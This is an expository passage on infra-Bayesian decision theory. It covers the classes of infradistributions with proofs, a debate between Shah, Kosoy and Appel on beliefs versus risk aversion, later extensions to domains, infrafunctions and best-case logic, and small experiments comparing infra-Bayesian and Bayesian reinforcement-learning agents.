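In general, each minimal point of an infradistribution has its own mass λ and constant b. Normalization requires only that some pair has b = 0, that some pair has λ + b = 1, and that no pair has λ + b below 1. In their December 2020 follow-up, Appel and Kosoy described six classes of beliefs, each with a stricter rule for its minimal points, and matched each rule to a property of h. In the table, a is any nonnegative number and c is any real number.

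| Class | Property of h | Minimal points |
|---|---|---|
| homogeneous | h(af) = a·h(f) | b = 0 |
| 1-Lipschitz | changing f by at most d everywhere changes h(f) by at most d | λ ≤ 1 |
| cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) | λ + b = 1 |
| C-additive | h(f + c) = h(f) + c | λ = 1 |
| crisp | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) | λ = 1 and b = 0 |
| sharp | h(f) is the minimum of f on a compact set C | all probability distributions on C, with b = 0 |

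The belief that the coin's bias is between 0.3 and 0.6 is crisp. Crisp beliefs are the sets of probability distributions in Walley's and Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorems, and Appel and Kosoy regard them as the most important class. C-additive beliefs correspond to variational preferences, with b as the penalty. Someone who knows only that the outcome lies in C has a sharp belief.

Geometrically, if h is homogeneous, its graph is straight along every ray of payoffs that starts at the sure payoff 0. If h is cohomogeneous, the rays start at the sure payoff 1 instead.

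### Proofs by large payoffs

For the C-additive row, suppose we know only that h(c) = c for every constant payoff c. A pair (m,b) in H must satisfy λc + b ≥ c, or

b ≥ (1 − λ)·c for every real c.

If λ < 1, a large enough positive c violates this. If λ > 1, a large enough negative c does. So every pair in H has λ = 1. Conversely, if every minimal point has λ = 1, then adding c to f adds c to each value m(f) + b and therefore to their infimum, so h(f + c) = h(f) + c. Setting f = 0 gives h(c) = c. To show that h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every payoff f and constant c, it is therefore enough to check that h(c) = c for every constant c.

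Appel and Kosoy proved the homogeneous and cohomogeneous rows with separating hyperplanes, but a shorter proof again uses large payoffs. Let h be homogeneous and let (m,b) be in H. Then a·m(f) + b ≥ a·h(f) for every a > 0. Dividing by a and letting a grow gives m(f) ≥ h(f), so (m,0) is in H and the minimal point with measure m has b = 0. Conversely, if every minimal point has b = 0, then h is an infimum of linear functionals m(f), so it is homogeneous.

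If h is cohomogeneous, we do the same along a ray from 1. Membership in H gives

λ + a·m(f) + b ≥ 1 − a + a·h(1 + f),

and dividing by a as before leaves m(f) ≥ h(1 + f) − 1. With g = 1 + f, this becomes m(g) + (1 − λ) ≥ h(g), so the pair (m, 1 − λ) is in H. Since no pair has λ + b below 1, its constant cannot be lowered. Conversely, if b = 1 − λ, the value of the pair at 1 + af is 1 + a·m(f), which is linear in a.

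The 1-Lipschitz row follows from the equality between the Lipschitz constant and the supremum of the masses.

Any two of the conditions b = 0, λ = 1 and λ + b = 1 imply the third, so a belief that belongs to two of the corresponding classes is crisp. A homogeneous belief that is 1-Lipschitz is also crisp, because b = 0 and λ ≤ 1, and λ + b ≥ 1 by normalization, so λ = 1.

Sharp beliefs are extreme points of the crisp ones, meaning no sharp belief is a mixture of two different crisp beliefs. Suppose a sharp belief on C is such a mixture. For each x in C, the belief's set contains the point mass δₓ, which is an average of two distributions only if both are δₓ. So both components contain every point mass on C, and therefore every distribution on C. Neither can contain a distribution that puts weight outside C, so they are equal.

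For a two-sided coin there are three sharp beliefs: certainty of heads, certainty of tails, and complete ignorance. They are the only extreme points, and every crisp belief about the coin is a mixture of them. The coin with a bias between 0.3 and 0.6, for example, has

h(f) = 0.3·f(H) + 0.4·f(T) + 0.3·min{ f(H), f(T) }.

Appel and Kosoy suspected that larger spaces have other extreme points. With three outcomes x, y and z, one of them is min{ f(x), (f(y) + f(z))/2 }. Its set is the segment from the distribution that is certain of x to the one that gives y and z probability 1/2 each. If two different crisp infradistributions averaged to it, their sets would be segments from the same starting point in the same direction, one shorter than this segment and one longer. The longer one would need negative probabilities, so no such pair exists.

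### One belief from each class

Let the outcomes be 0 and 1, and write f₀ and f₁ for the payoffs. The functional

min{ 3f₀, f₁ }

is homogeneous but not crisp. Its minimal points are the measures on the segment from weight 3 on outcome 0 to weight 1 on outcome 1, with masses from 1 to 3 and no constants. It values a sure gain of 1 at 1 but a sure loss of 1 at −3. Someone who accepts sets of measures but objects to guaranteed payoffs in the form of a constant b would arrive at beliefs of this kind.

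The functional

min{ f₀, (1 + f₁)/2 }

is cohomogeneous. One of its minimal points has weight 1 on outcome 0 and no constant, and another has weight ½ on outcome 1 and the constant ½. Appel and Kosoy read λ as the probability that the experiment takes place and b as the probability that it never starts and the person receives 1 instead. Under this reading, the second pair is a coin that always lands on 1, in an experiment that has an even chance of being called off. A mass above 1 can't be read this way, because λ would then be a probability greater than 1. Sure payoffs up to 1 keep their value, but a sure payoff of 3 is worth only 2.

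For a C-additive belief, take a fair coin and let

h(f) = −ln( ½e^(−f₀) + ½e^(−f₁) ).

Adding c to both payoffs multiplies the average inside the logarithm by e^(−c), so it adds c to h. Every minimal point is therefore a probability distribution with a constant. To find the constant when outcome 1 has probability q, we maximize h(f) − (1 − q)f₀ − q·f₁ over f. Only the difference t = f₁ − f₀ matters, and the maximum is at t = ln((1 − q)/q). Substituting gives

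b = ln 2 + q·ln q + (1 − q)·ln(1 − q).

This is the relative entropy of the biased coin with respect to the fair one, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is 0 for the fair coin and rises to ln 2, about 0.69, for a coin that always lands the same way. Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences use the same penalty.

The payoff (0,1), which is 0 on outcome 0 and 1 on outcome 1, has value −ln(½ + ½e⁻¹), or about 0.38. The worst case in the set is at q ≈ 0.27, where the average payoff of 0.27 and the constant of 0.11 add up to this value. Doubling the payoff to (0,2) raises the value only to 0.57. However large the payoff on outcome 1 becomes, the value stays below ln 2, or about 0.69, because the set contains the coin that always lands on 0, paired with the constant ln 2.

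### Which operations preserve the classes

Mixing beliefs preserves every class except the sharp one. For example, mixing certainty of heads equally with certainty of tails gives a fair coin, which is crisp but not sharp. Taking the minimum of two beliefs preserves all six classes, and so does taking their least upper bound when it exists.

Updating preserves very few of these classes. When the off-event payoff g is 0, the update rule divides each constant by a positive number and adds nothing to it, so homogeneous beliefs stay homogeneous. When g = 1, the weight that a measure loses outside the event is added to its constant, so cohomogeneous beliefs stay cohomogeneous. The earlier update on "a or b" shows both effects. When g was 0.5 in that example, neither the homogeneous nor the cohomogeneous condition held for both pairs, and the updated belief belonged to none of the six classes.

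C-additivity matters most for chained beliefs, in which a belief K(x) about a second outcome depends on the first outcome x. A payoff that depends only on x should have the same value whether or not the second stage is included. For such a payoff, the chained functional evaluates each K(x) at a constant and then applies h, so the two values agree if every K(x) returns constants unchanged.

If the second stage is not C-additive, it can change the value of a bet even when it is irrelevant to the outcome. Suppose the first stage is a fair coin toss and the second has the functional min{3f₀, f₁} whatever the toss shows. A bet that loses 1 if the coin lands heads has an average of −0.5. Its value under the chained belief is −1.5, because the second stage triples the loss. With n such stages in a row, a sure loss of 1 has the value −3ⁿ. Appel and Kosoy proved that infinite chains work when every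 stage is C-additive, and left open whether a weaker condition would be enough.

### What the unit interval hides

The proof for the C-additive row used sure payoffs of both signs and any size. If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, most of those tests are unavailable. Consider

h(f) = min{ (f₀ + f₁)/2, 2f₀ }.

For a sure payoff c between 0 and 1, this is min{c, 2c} = c, so h returns every such constant unchanged. But h is not C-additive, because h(0, 0.5) = 0 and adding 0.5 to both outcomes gives h(0.5, 1) = 0.75 rather than 0.5.

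One of the minimal points has weight 2 on outcome 0, and the test should have excluded it. The test requires b ≥ (1 − λ)·c. With λ = 2 and b = 0, this becomes 0 ≥ −c, which holds for every c from 0 to 1. The extra mass would show up if we extended the same formula to losses, because a sure loss of 1 would then get the value −2.

On [0,1], the condition h(c) = c is much weaker than h(f + c) = h(f) + c, although the two are equivalent on the larger domain. Appel and Kosoy found that infinite chains on [0,1] need a different assumption, which is slightly weaker than 1-Lipschitz.

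### A belief or an attitude to risk?

The duality turns every functional that meets the conditions into a set of pairs, including functionals that one would normally explain by a dislike of risk. The functional in the fair-coin example above is one of these. Suppose a person is certain that the coin is fair and has the utility −e^(−x) for x dollars, so that each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. She considers a bet f as good as the sure amount −ln(½e^(−f₀) + ½e^(−f₁)), which is the value of that functional. Although she has no doubt about the coin, the corresponding set contains every possible bias, including a coin that always lands on 1.

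Rohin Shah raised this problem in the comments on the introduction to the infra-Bayesianism sequence, while summarizing the sequence for a newsletter on AI alignment. An interview with Kosoy on the podcast AXRP (2021) had helped Shah understand the theory, but Shah saw nothing in the theory that required assuming the worst. The obvious justification was risk aversion, but Shah thought human risk aversion looks quite different from literal worst-case reasoning.

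Kosoy answered that the two might not be so different, since by the duality infradistributions are just concave expectation functionals, which are a fairly general way to put risk aversion into decision theory. This made Shah more doubtful. If an infradistribution is supposed to both reflect reality and express an attitude to risk, these demands may conflict.

In Shah's example, the even bits of an infinite sequence come from a fair coin, and the odd bits come from another agent, whom an observer can't model exactly but suspects of choosing 1 slightly more often than 0. A risk-averse observer might bet a small amount on 1. Shah suggested that an observer whose belief reflects her ignorance of the agent would never bet on the odd bits. Shah asked whether the set obtained by duality from the risk-averse functional would mean anything.

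Appel replied that one can always interpret risk aversion as radical uncertainty about some part of the world, together with the assumption that this part will turn out badly. A person can also hold several hypotheses about the odd bits at once. Suppose she gives equal probability to two hypotheses about a bit, one of complete ignorance and one that it is 1 with probability 0.6. If a winning bet on 1 earns a profit of r times the stake, each dollar she bets is worth −1 under complete ignorance and 0.6r − 0.4 under the other hypothesis. The average is positive when r is above 7/3, so she takes only very favourable bets. Appel expected such a person to bet on the odd bits occasionally over a long sequence and to stop if she kept losing.

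### Kosoy's quarter-dollar bet

Kosoy considered how much an agent should bet. If utility is linear in money and the agent's belief is crisp, staking x dollars on a bet g changes the value of the agent's wealth by x·h(g). This is linear in x, so it is always optimal to bet either everything or nothing. For the coin with a bias between 0.3 and 0.6, staking a dollar at even odds has a value of −0.4 if the bet is on heads and −0.2 if it is on tails, so the agent bets nothing.

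Other infradistributions can recommend something in between. Kosoy's example is the belief whose set comes from the measures 3δ₀ and δ₁, where δ₀ and δ₁ put weight 1 on outcomes 0 and 1. This is the functional min{3f₀, f₁}. Suppose she has half a dollar and can bet any part of it on either outcome at even odds. If she stakes x on outcome 1, she ends up with ½ − x or ½ + x, and the value is

min{ 3(½ − x), ½ + x }.

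The first expression falls as x grows and the second rises, so the best stake is x = ¼, where they are equal and the value is ¾. Betting nothing is worth ½, betting everything on outcome 1 is worth 0, and any bet on outcome 0 is worth less than ½.

Shah did not dispute the calculation but asked which facts about the world determine the set of measures. It seemed to Shah that Kosoy had found a set that rationalizes a given behaviour, when one should choose the set based on those facts and then see which behaviour follows.

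Economists face a version of this question. *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) describes Daniel Ellsberg's observation that people tend to prefer betting on a ball from an urn of known composition to betting on one from an unknown urn, whatever the colour. A dislike of risk doesn't explain this preference, though its usual name, ambiguity aversion, suggests an attitude. Someone who gave the same odds for both urns would be indifferent between them, however steeply her utility curved. The same comparison can separate the two readings of the fair-coin functional. Suppose the person is offered 1 dollar with a known probability of one half, using some other device. If her utility is linear and her caution concerns only this coin, she values the offer at 0.50. If she has the curved utility, she values it at 0.38, the same as the bet on the coin.

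### Sets as guarantees

Kosoy replied to Shah that a crisp infradistribution amounts to a claim about reality, that the true distribution is in the set. If it is, the person's expected utility is at least h(f). If not, there is no guarantee. Other infradistributions give a lower bound that varies with the true distribution. Kosoy described them as fuzzy properties of the distribution, which is where the name "crisp" comes from. In the introduction, Diffractor and Kosoy likewise present provable guarantees as lower bounds on expected utility, and note that a person who faces no real adversary will do better than the worst case.

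We can derive the varying bound from the pairs. If μ is the true distribution and H contains (λμ, b), then λμ(f) + b ≥ h(f), so

μ(f) ≥ (h(f) − b)/λ.

In Kosoy's example, let q be the true probability of outcome 1. The set contains the true distribution scaled to mass λ = 3/(1 + 2q), with constant 0, so her average payoff is at least h(f)·(1 + 2q)/3. For the quarter-dollar bet, h(f) = ¾ and the guarantee is ¼ + q/2. The bet pays ¼ on outcome 0 and ¾ on outcome 1, so its true average equals the guarantee for every q.

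The argument also works backwards. Suppose she wants a payoff whose average is at least v·(1 + 2q)/3 for every q, with v as large as possible. Both sides are linear in q, so it is enough to check q = 0 and q = 1, which require 3f₀ ≥ v and f₁ ≥ v. The largest possible v is therefore min{3f₀, f₁}, so choosing the best guarantee is the same as maximizing h. Kosoy mentioned an unpublished theorem that generalizes this. Given a family of increasingly strict demands on expected utility in each environment, and some mild assumptions, there is a belief of this kind for which the best policy is the one that meets the strictest demand possible.

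Kosoy added that for homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive beliefs, one can formally treat the infradistribution as a fuzzy set and assign each distribution a degree of membership. In the homogeneous case, a natural choice is 1/λ, using the smallest λ available for that distribution. In Kosoy's example, this degree is 1 for certainty of outcome 1 and 1/3 for certainty of outcome 0. In the C-additive case, the degree should fall as b rises, because the guaranteed average payoff is the functional's value minus b. For example, the fair-coin functional gives the payoff (0,1) a value of 0.38. If the true probability of outcome 1 is 0.1, b is 0.37, so the guaranteed average is 0.01.

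This gives a meaning to a set that is not crisp, but it doesn't explain why the weight on outcome 0 should be 3 and not 2. If that number only reflects which guarantee she would like, Shah's objection still applies.

Sometimes, though, the number does come from evidence. Suppose she began with a crisp belief about three outcomes, 0, 1 and "neither". One distribution gave probability 0.6 to outcome 0 and the rest to "neither", another gave 0.2 to outcome 1 and the rest to "neither", and she allowed all their mixtures. She then learns that "neither" did not occur. With g = 0, the update divides the remaining weights by 0.2, which leaves 3δ₀, δ₁ and their mixtures. The 3 is the ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions gave to what she observed. Every homogeneous infradistribution can be produced from a crisp one in this way. To construct the crisp one, we scale down the measures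 of the homogeneous one until none has mass above 1, then put the missing weight on an extra outcome, which the observation rules out.

But the result also depends on what she would have received if "neither" had occurred. With g = 1, the same observation turns the same crisp belief into min{ f₀, (2 + f₁)/3 }, which is cohomogeneous. With her half dollar, she would again stake a quarter dollar for a value of ¾, but on outcome 0 instead of outcome 1. Shah's summary notes that one cannot update b without specifying a utility function. The updated set therefore depends on her payoffs as well as on the facts, even if she started from a plain claim about which distributions are possible.

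## Later proofs, the best-case version and computation, 2021 to 2026

After December 2020, Appel extended the duality to outcome spaces from computer science and corrected the theorem for non-compact spaces. Both changes required new proofs because the old ones relied on properties of payoff functions that no longer held.

### Payoffs that jump

Domain theory gives a mathematical meaning to computer programs. It treats each data type as a partially ordered space in which higher points carry more information, and the bottom point ⊥ stands for a computation that never finishes. In March 2021 Appel defined beliefs over such spaces, with programming languages like Haskell in mind. Appel used only the functional form, having found it the easiest to generalize.

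Domain theory works with lower semicontinuous payoffs, such as the indicator function of an open set, and allows them to take the value +∞. An infradistribution h on a compact metric space is defined only for continuous payoffs, but every lower semicontinuous payoff f on such a space is the limit of an increasing sequence of continuous ones, f₁ ≤ f₂ ≤ …. So one can define h(f) as the limit of h(fₙ), provided that every such sequence gives the same limit.

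The set form gives a short proof that it does. Suppose h(fₙ) ≤ c for every n. For each n, the pairs (m,b) in H with m(fₙ) + b ≤ c form a nonempty compact set. These sets are nested because the payoffs increase, so some pair belongs to all of them. By the monotone convergence theorem for ordinary measures, this pair satisfies m(f) + b ≤ c. Hence the limit of h(fₙ) is the infimum of m(f) + b over H, whichever sequence we choose. Diffractor (2021) also proved in *Infra-Domain proofs 1* that an increasing limit of lower semicontinuous functions with lower bounds is again lower semicontinuous, so repeating the process adds no new payoffs.

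The sequence has to increase, as the following example shows. Let h(f) be the minimum of f on the interval from 0 to 1, and let fₙ be 1 everywhere except for a narrow V-shaped dip that reaches 0 at the point 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the dip narrows and moves towards 0, and fₙ converges to 1 at every point. Under any single probability distribution, the average of fₙ tends to 1. But h(fₙ) is always 0, because the worst distribution changes with n and always puts all its probability at the bottom of the dip.

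On a domain, payoffs must also respect the information order. Suppose a program returns 0, returns 1 or never halts (⊥). A payoff f must then satisfy f(⊥) ≤ f(0) and f(⊥) ≤ f(1). Someone who is certain that the program never halts assigns f the expectation f(⊥). This is the lowest value of f, so her worst-case expectations are the same as those of someone who knows nothing. In the set form, moving weight from ⊥ to 0 or 1 never lowers the expectation of f, so the standard set for her belief contains every distribution over the three outcomes.

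### A proof without subtraction

Appel calls the duality the fundamental theorem of inframeasures, and for some time it had no proof on domains. If a payoff f has f(⊥) < f(0), then −f breaks the order condition and is not a payoff. One can therefore add payoffs and multiply them by nonnegative numbers, but not always subtract them. They form a cone rather than a vector space, so the usual Hahn–Banach theorem, which needs a vector space, does not apply.

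Roth (2000), in *Hahn-Banach Type Theorems for Locally Convex Cones*, had proved a sandwich theorem for functionals on ordered cones, including functionals that take the value +∞. Appel reworked that theorem for this purpose. The new version requires the concave functional to be Scott-continuous, meaning that it preserves limits of increasing families of payoffs. If this functional is nowhere above a convex functional, then a Scott-continuous affine functional lies between them.

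We can recover h from this. If h(f₀) is finite at a payoff f₀, the function φ that equals h(f₀) at f₀ and +∞ at every other payoff is convex and nowhere below h. Some affine functional therefore lies between h and φ, so it is on or above h everywhere and equals h at f₀. If h(f₀) is +∞, every affine functional above h is also +∞ at f₀. So h is the infimum of the affine functionals above it, on a class of domains that includes the Haskell types.

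With finitely many outcomes and payoffs of any size, the duality needs only the fact that a convex function F on a finite-dimensional space equals its double conjugate F\*\*. Rischel's *Convex Duality made Difficult* (2026) reproves this using category theory, treating the double conjugate as a game between a player who picks a point and an opponent who picks a slope. F\*\* = F means that the order of their moves makes no difference.

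### The right convergence for payoffs

Appel also found the gap in the December 2020 proof for Polish spaces. The counterexample was the lower limit of a sequence, which no set of a-measures represents. Appel traced the gap to using the greatest difference between two payoffs as the distance between them. The proof needed strict convergence instead, in which the payoffs fₙ converge uniformly on every compact set and share a common bound.

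If payoffs fₙ converge strictly to f and distributions μₙ converge weakly to μ, then the expectations μₙ(fₙ) converge to μ(f). If fₙ does not converge strictly to f, this fails for some weakly convergent sequence of distributions. On the natural numbers, the payoffs that are 0 up to n and 1 afterwards converge strictly to 0, but each has lower limit 1, so the lower limit is not continuous under strict convergence.

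The repaired theorem requires h to preserve limits of decreasing families of payoffs, a condition much like Delbaen and Nendel's. Appel then proved that full continuity, in the topology that goes with strict convergence, is equivalent to a weaker form of compact almost-support, in which the compact set may depend on the size of the payoffs as well as on ε. The corresponding condition on the set is that the minimal points with constants below any given bound have compact closure.

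This admits some beliefs that the December 2020 definition excluded, such as inf (f(n) + n − 1) on the natural numbers, where only finitely many point masses have constants below any given bound. Appel made the new continuity condition part of the definition and also admitted the functional that is +∞ everywhere. That functional corresponds to the empty set, so any two beliefs now have an intersection, even if they contradict each other.

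### Infrafunctions

On a compact space, the expression m(f) treats payoff functions and signed measures symmetrically, so the duality also works with their roles exchanged. An infrafunction F is a concave function of measures. Equally, it is a set of pairs (f,b), each made of a payoff function and a constant, with

F(m) = the infimum of m(f) + b over all pairs in the set.

Appel mainly uses infrafunctions to explain when randomizing helps. Suppose someone takes action A with probability p and action B otherwise. If she values each p by its average payoff, F is linear in p and she does at least as well by always picking the better action. But if an opponent knows p and tries to guess her action, she wins with probability min{p, 1−p}, which is highest at p = ½. The set behind this function contains the payoffs (1,0) and (0,1), one for each guess.

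The duality finds such a set for any continuous concave F, even when no opponent is in sight. For example,

√(p(1−p)) = the infimum over u > 0 of p·u + (1−p)/(4u).

So a person with this F acts as if an opponent picks any positive u, then sets the payoff of A to u and the payoff of B to 1/(4u).

This F also comes from bargaining. If one person wants A and another wants B, their expected gains are p and 1−p, and Nash's bargaining rule maximizes the product of the gains. A comment on *infrafunctions and robust optimization* therefore proposed combining people's infrafunctions by geometric averages. A geometric average of nonnegative concave functions is concave, so the result is another infrafunction and can be used in further bargaining. Multiplying one person's function by 1,000 does not change where the maximum occurs, so nobody gains influence by having larger utilities.

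Appel also proved a theorem, based on an idea of Kosoy's, about demands on expected utility in different environments. Let V(e,x) measure how satisfied a person is with expected utility x in environment e. The person wants the policy that maximizes the lowest V over all environments. If V is concave in x, it is an infimum of lines λx + b. Each environment e then contributes the pairs (λμₑ, b), where μₑ is the distribution of outcomes that the policy produces in e. The lowest V is the worst-case expectation over all these pairs. For example, if V(e,x) = min{2x, (1+x)/2}, the pairs are (2μₑ, 0) and (½μₑ, ½).

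If V is not concave, Appel applies one increasing function to all its values, which makes it concave in every environment and leaves her ranking of policies unchanged. This rescaling requires the slope of V in x to stay above some positive number and the second derivative to stay below some bound. Here the masses and constants come from her standards for each environment, not from evidence about which environment she is in.

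### The best-case version

Taking the highest value over a set instead of the lowest describes an optimist. Vanessa and Diffractor introduced this version in December 2020 under the name ultradistributions. It needs no separate duality theorem, because a change of sign turns one version into the other:

−h(−f) = the supremum of m(f) − b over all (m,b) in H.

This is the convex function F(f) from the conjugate formula. For the coin with a bias between 0.3 and 0.6, it is the larger of the two averages, so a ticket on heads is worth 0.6 and one on tails is worth 0.7.

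When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, −f usually falls outside the range, so one uses 1−f instead. If λ is the mass of m, then

1 − h(1−f) = the supremum of m(f) + (1 − λ − b).

For an ordinary measure m with λ + b ≤ 1, the pair (m,b) amounts to a probability distribution over X and two extra outcomes. One always has value 1 and has probability b, and the other always has value 0 and has probability 1 − λ − b. Replacing f by 1−f exchanges these two outcomes. In a cohomogeneous belief, every minimal point has λ + b = 1, so the new constant, 1 − λ − b, is 0 and the best-case value is the supremum of m(f).

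Work on infra-Bayesian logic, an idea of Kosoy's that other researchers developed, uses homogeneous ultracontributions. These are nonempty, closed, convex sets of ordinary measures with mass at most 1. If such a set contains a measure, it also contains every smaller one. This condition replaces upper completion, since removing mass from a measure never raises the best case for payoffs that are 0 or more. These sets can also express caution, because if f is a loss, its highest expected value is the worst case.

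These sets suit logic because they need neither constants nor negative weights, and because their intersections are never empty, since every ultracontribution contains the zero measure. In this logic, "and" is intersection, "or" is the closed convex hull of the union, and "false" is the set that contains only the zero measure. The sets for "the coin is certain to land heads" and "the coin is certain to land tails" share only the zero measure, so together they give "false", whereas the least upper bound of the same two beliefs in the first theorem was a valid infradistribution.

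Milder conflicts give intermediate results. If one statement puts the probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.4 and another puts it between 0.5 and 0.6, the largest measure in both sets has weight 0.4 on heads and 0.5 on tails. Its mass is 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the gap between the two ranges.

The logic lacks some familiar laws, including the distributive law for "and" over "or". "Certain heads or certain tails" is the set of all measures with mass at most 1, so its conjunction with "the coin is fair" is just "the coin is fair". But "fair and certain heads, or fair and certain tails" contains only measures with mass at most ½. "And" is also discontinuous. On the interval from 0 to 1, the conjunction of certainty of the point 1/n and certainty of the point 0 is "false" for every n, but in the limit both statements become certainty of 0, and so does their conjunction. The researchers found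 no category of spaces that works for the full logic, which allows statements about statements, but a first-order version on finite sets does work.

### Storing a belief in a program

A computer cannot store an infinite set of pairs, so the programs in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* store only the extremal minimal points, which are the minimal points that are not mixtures of others. These points are enough for the same reason that the biases 0.3 and 0.6 are enough for the coin.

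With finitely many pairs, h is the minimum of finitely many affine functionals, so its graph consists of flat pieces. A curved functional such as −ln(½e^(−f₀) + ½e^(−f₁)) has infinitely many extremal minimal points, so a finite list of pairs can only approximate it.

Joining beliefs without odds adds their numbers of stored points. Mixing them with known odds multiplies those numbers, because the programs average every combination of one point from each belief's list. Ten beliefs with two points each can therefore produce 1,024 averages, though many may be redundant. For example, if each of the ten beliefs is a segment of distributions over three outcomes, the mixture is a polygon with at most 20 corners. Updating never adds extremal points, because it maps segments to segments.

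The first experiment checked the programs against ordinary Bayesian learning. The four tasks were two-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two arms with unknown chances of giving a reward of 1. With a single pair in the list, the infra-Bayesian program made the same choices as a Bayesian one in all four.

In the second experiment, the chances could change at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian program always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst it loses 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, while a program that always chooses arm 1 can lose 0.5. The Bayesian programs used for comparison put all their probability on one corner of the permitted range. A Bayesian program with a uniform prior would also have favoured arm 2.

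Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the player to leave a visible $1 behind. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α. The program correctly switched between the two choices at α = 0.55, where they earn the same. It had the payoffs and α in advance, so the test was more about beliefs that depend on the player's policy than about worst cases.

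In the last experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm more likely to give the reward was also a trap that could lose 1,000. The infra-Bayesian program assigned no probabilities to whether the world was safe or risky, but it used ordinary probabilities for which arm was more likely to give the reward. The table gives the results for this program and for a Bayesian one that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected loss compared with the best policy for the true world.

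| Share of risky worlds | Program | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian program did far better than a Bayesian program with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. The median was 39.6, equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times, since each such choice adds 0.4 to the regret.

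These programs handle only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, and their guaranteed regret bounds still grow linearly with the number of steps. Diffractor's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* studies regret in a more general setting. It uses only convex sets of probability distributions, so it needs only the crisp case of the duality. Each model assigns such a set to every decision, and an adversary who knows the past may pick any distribution in it.
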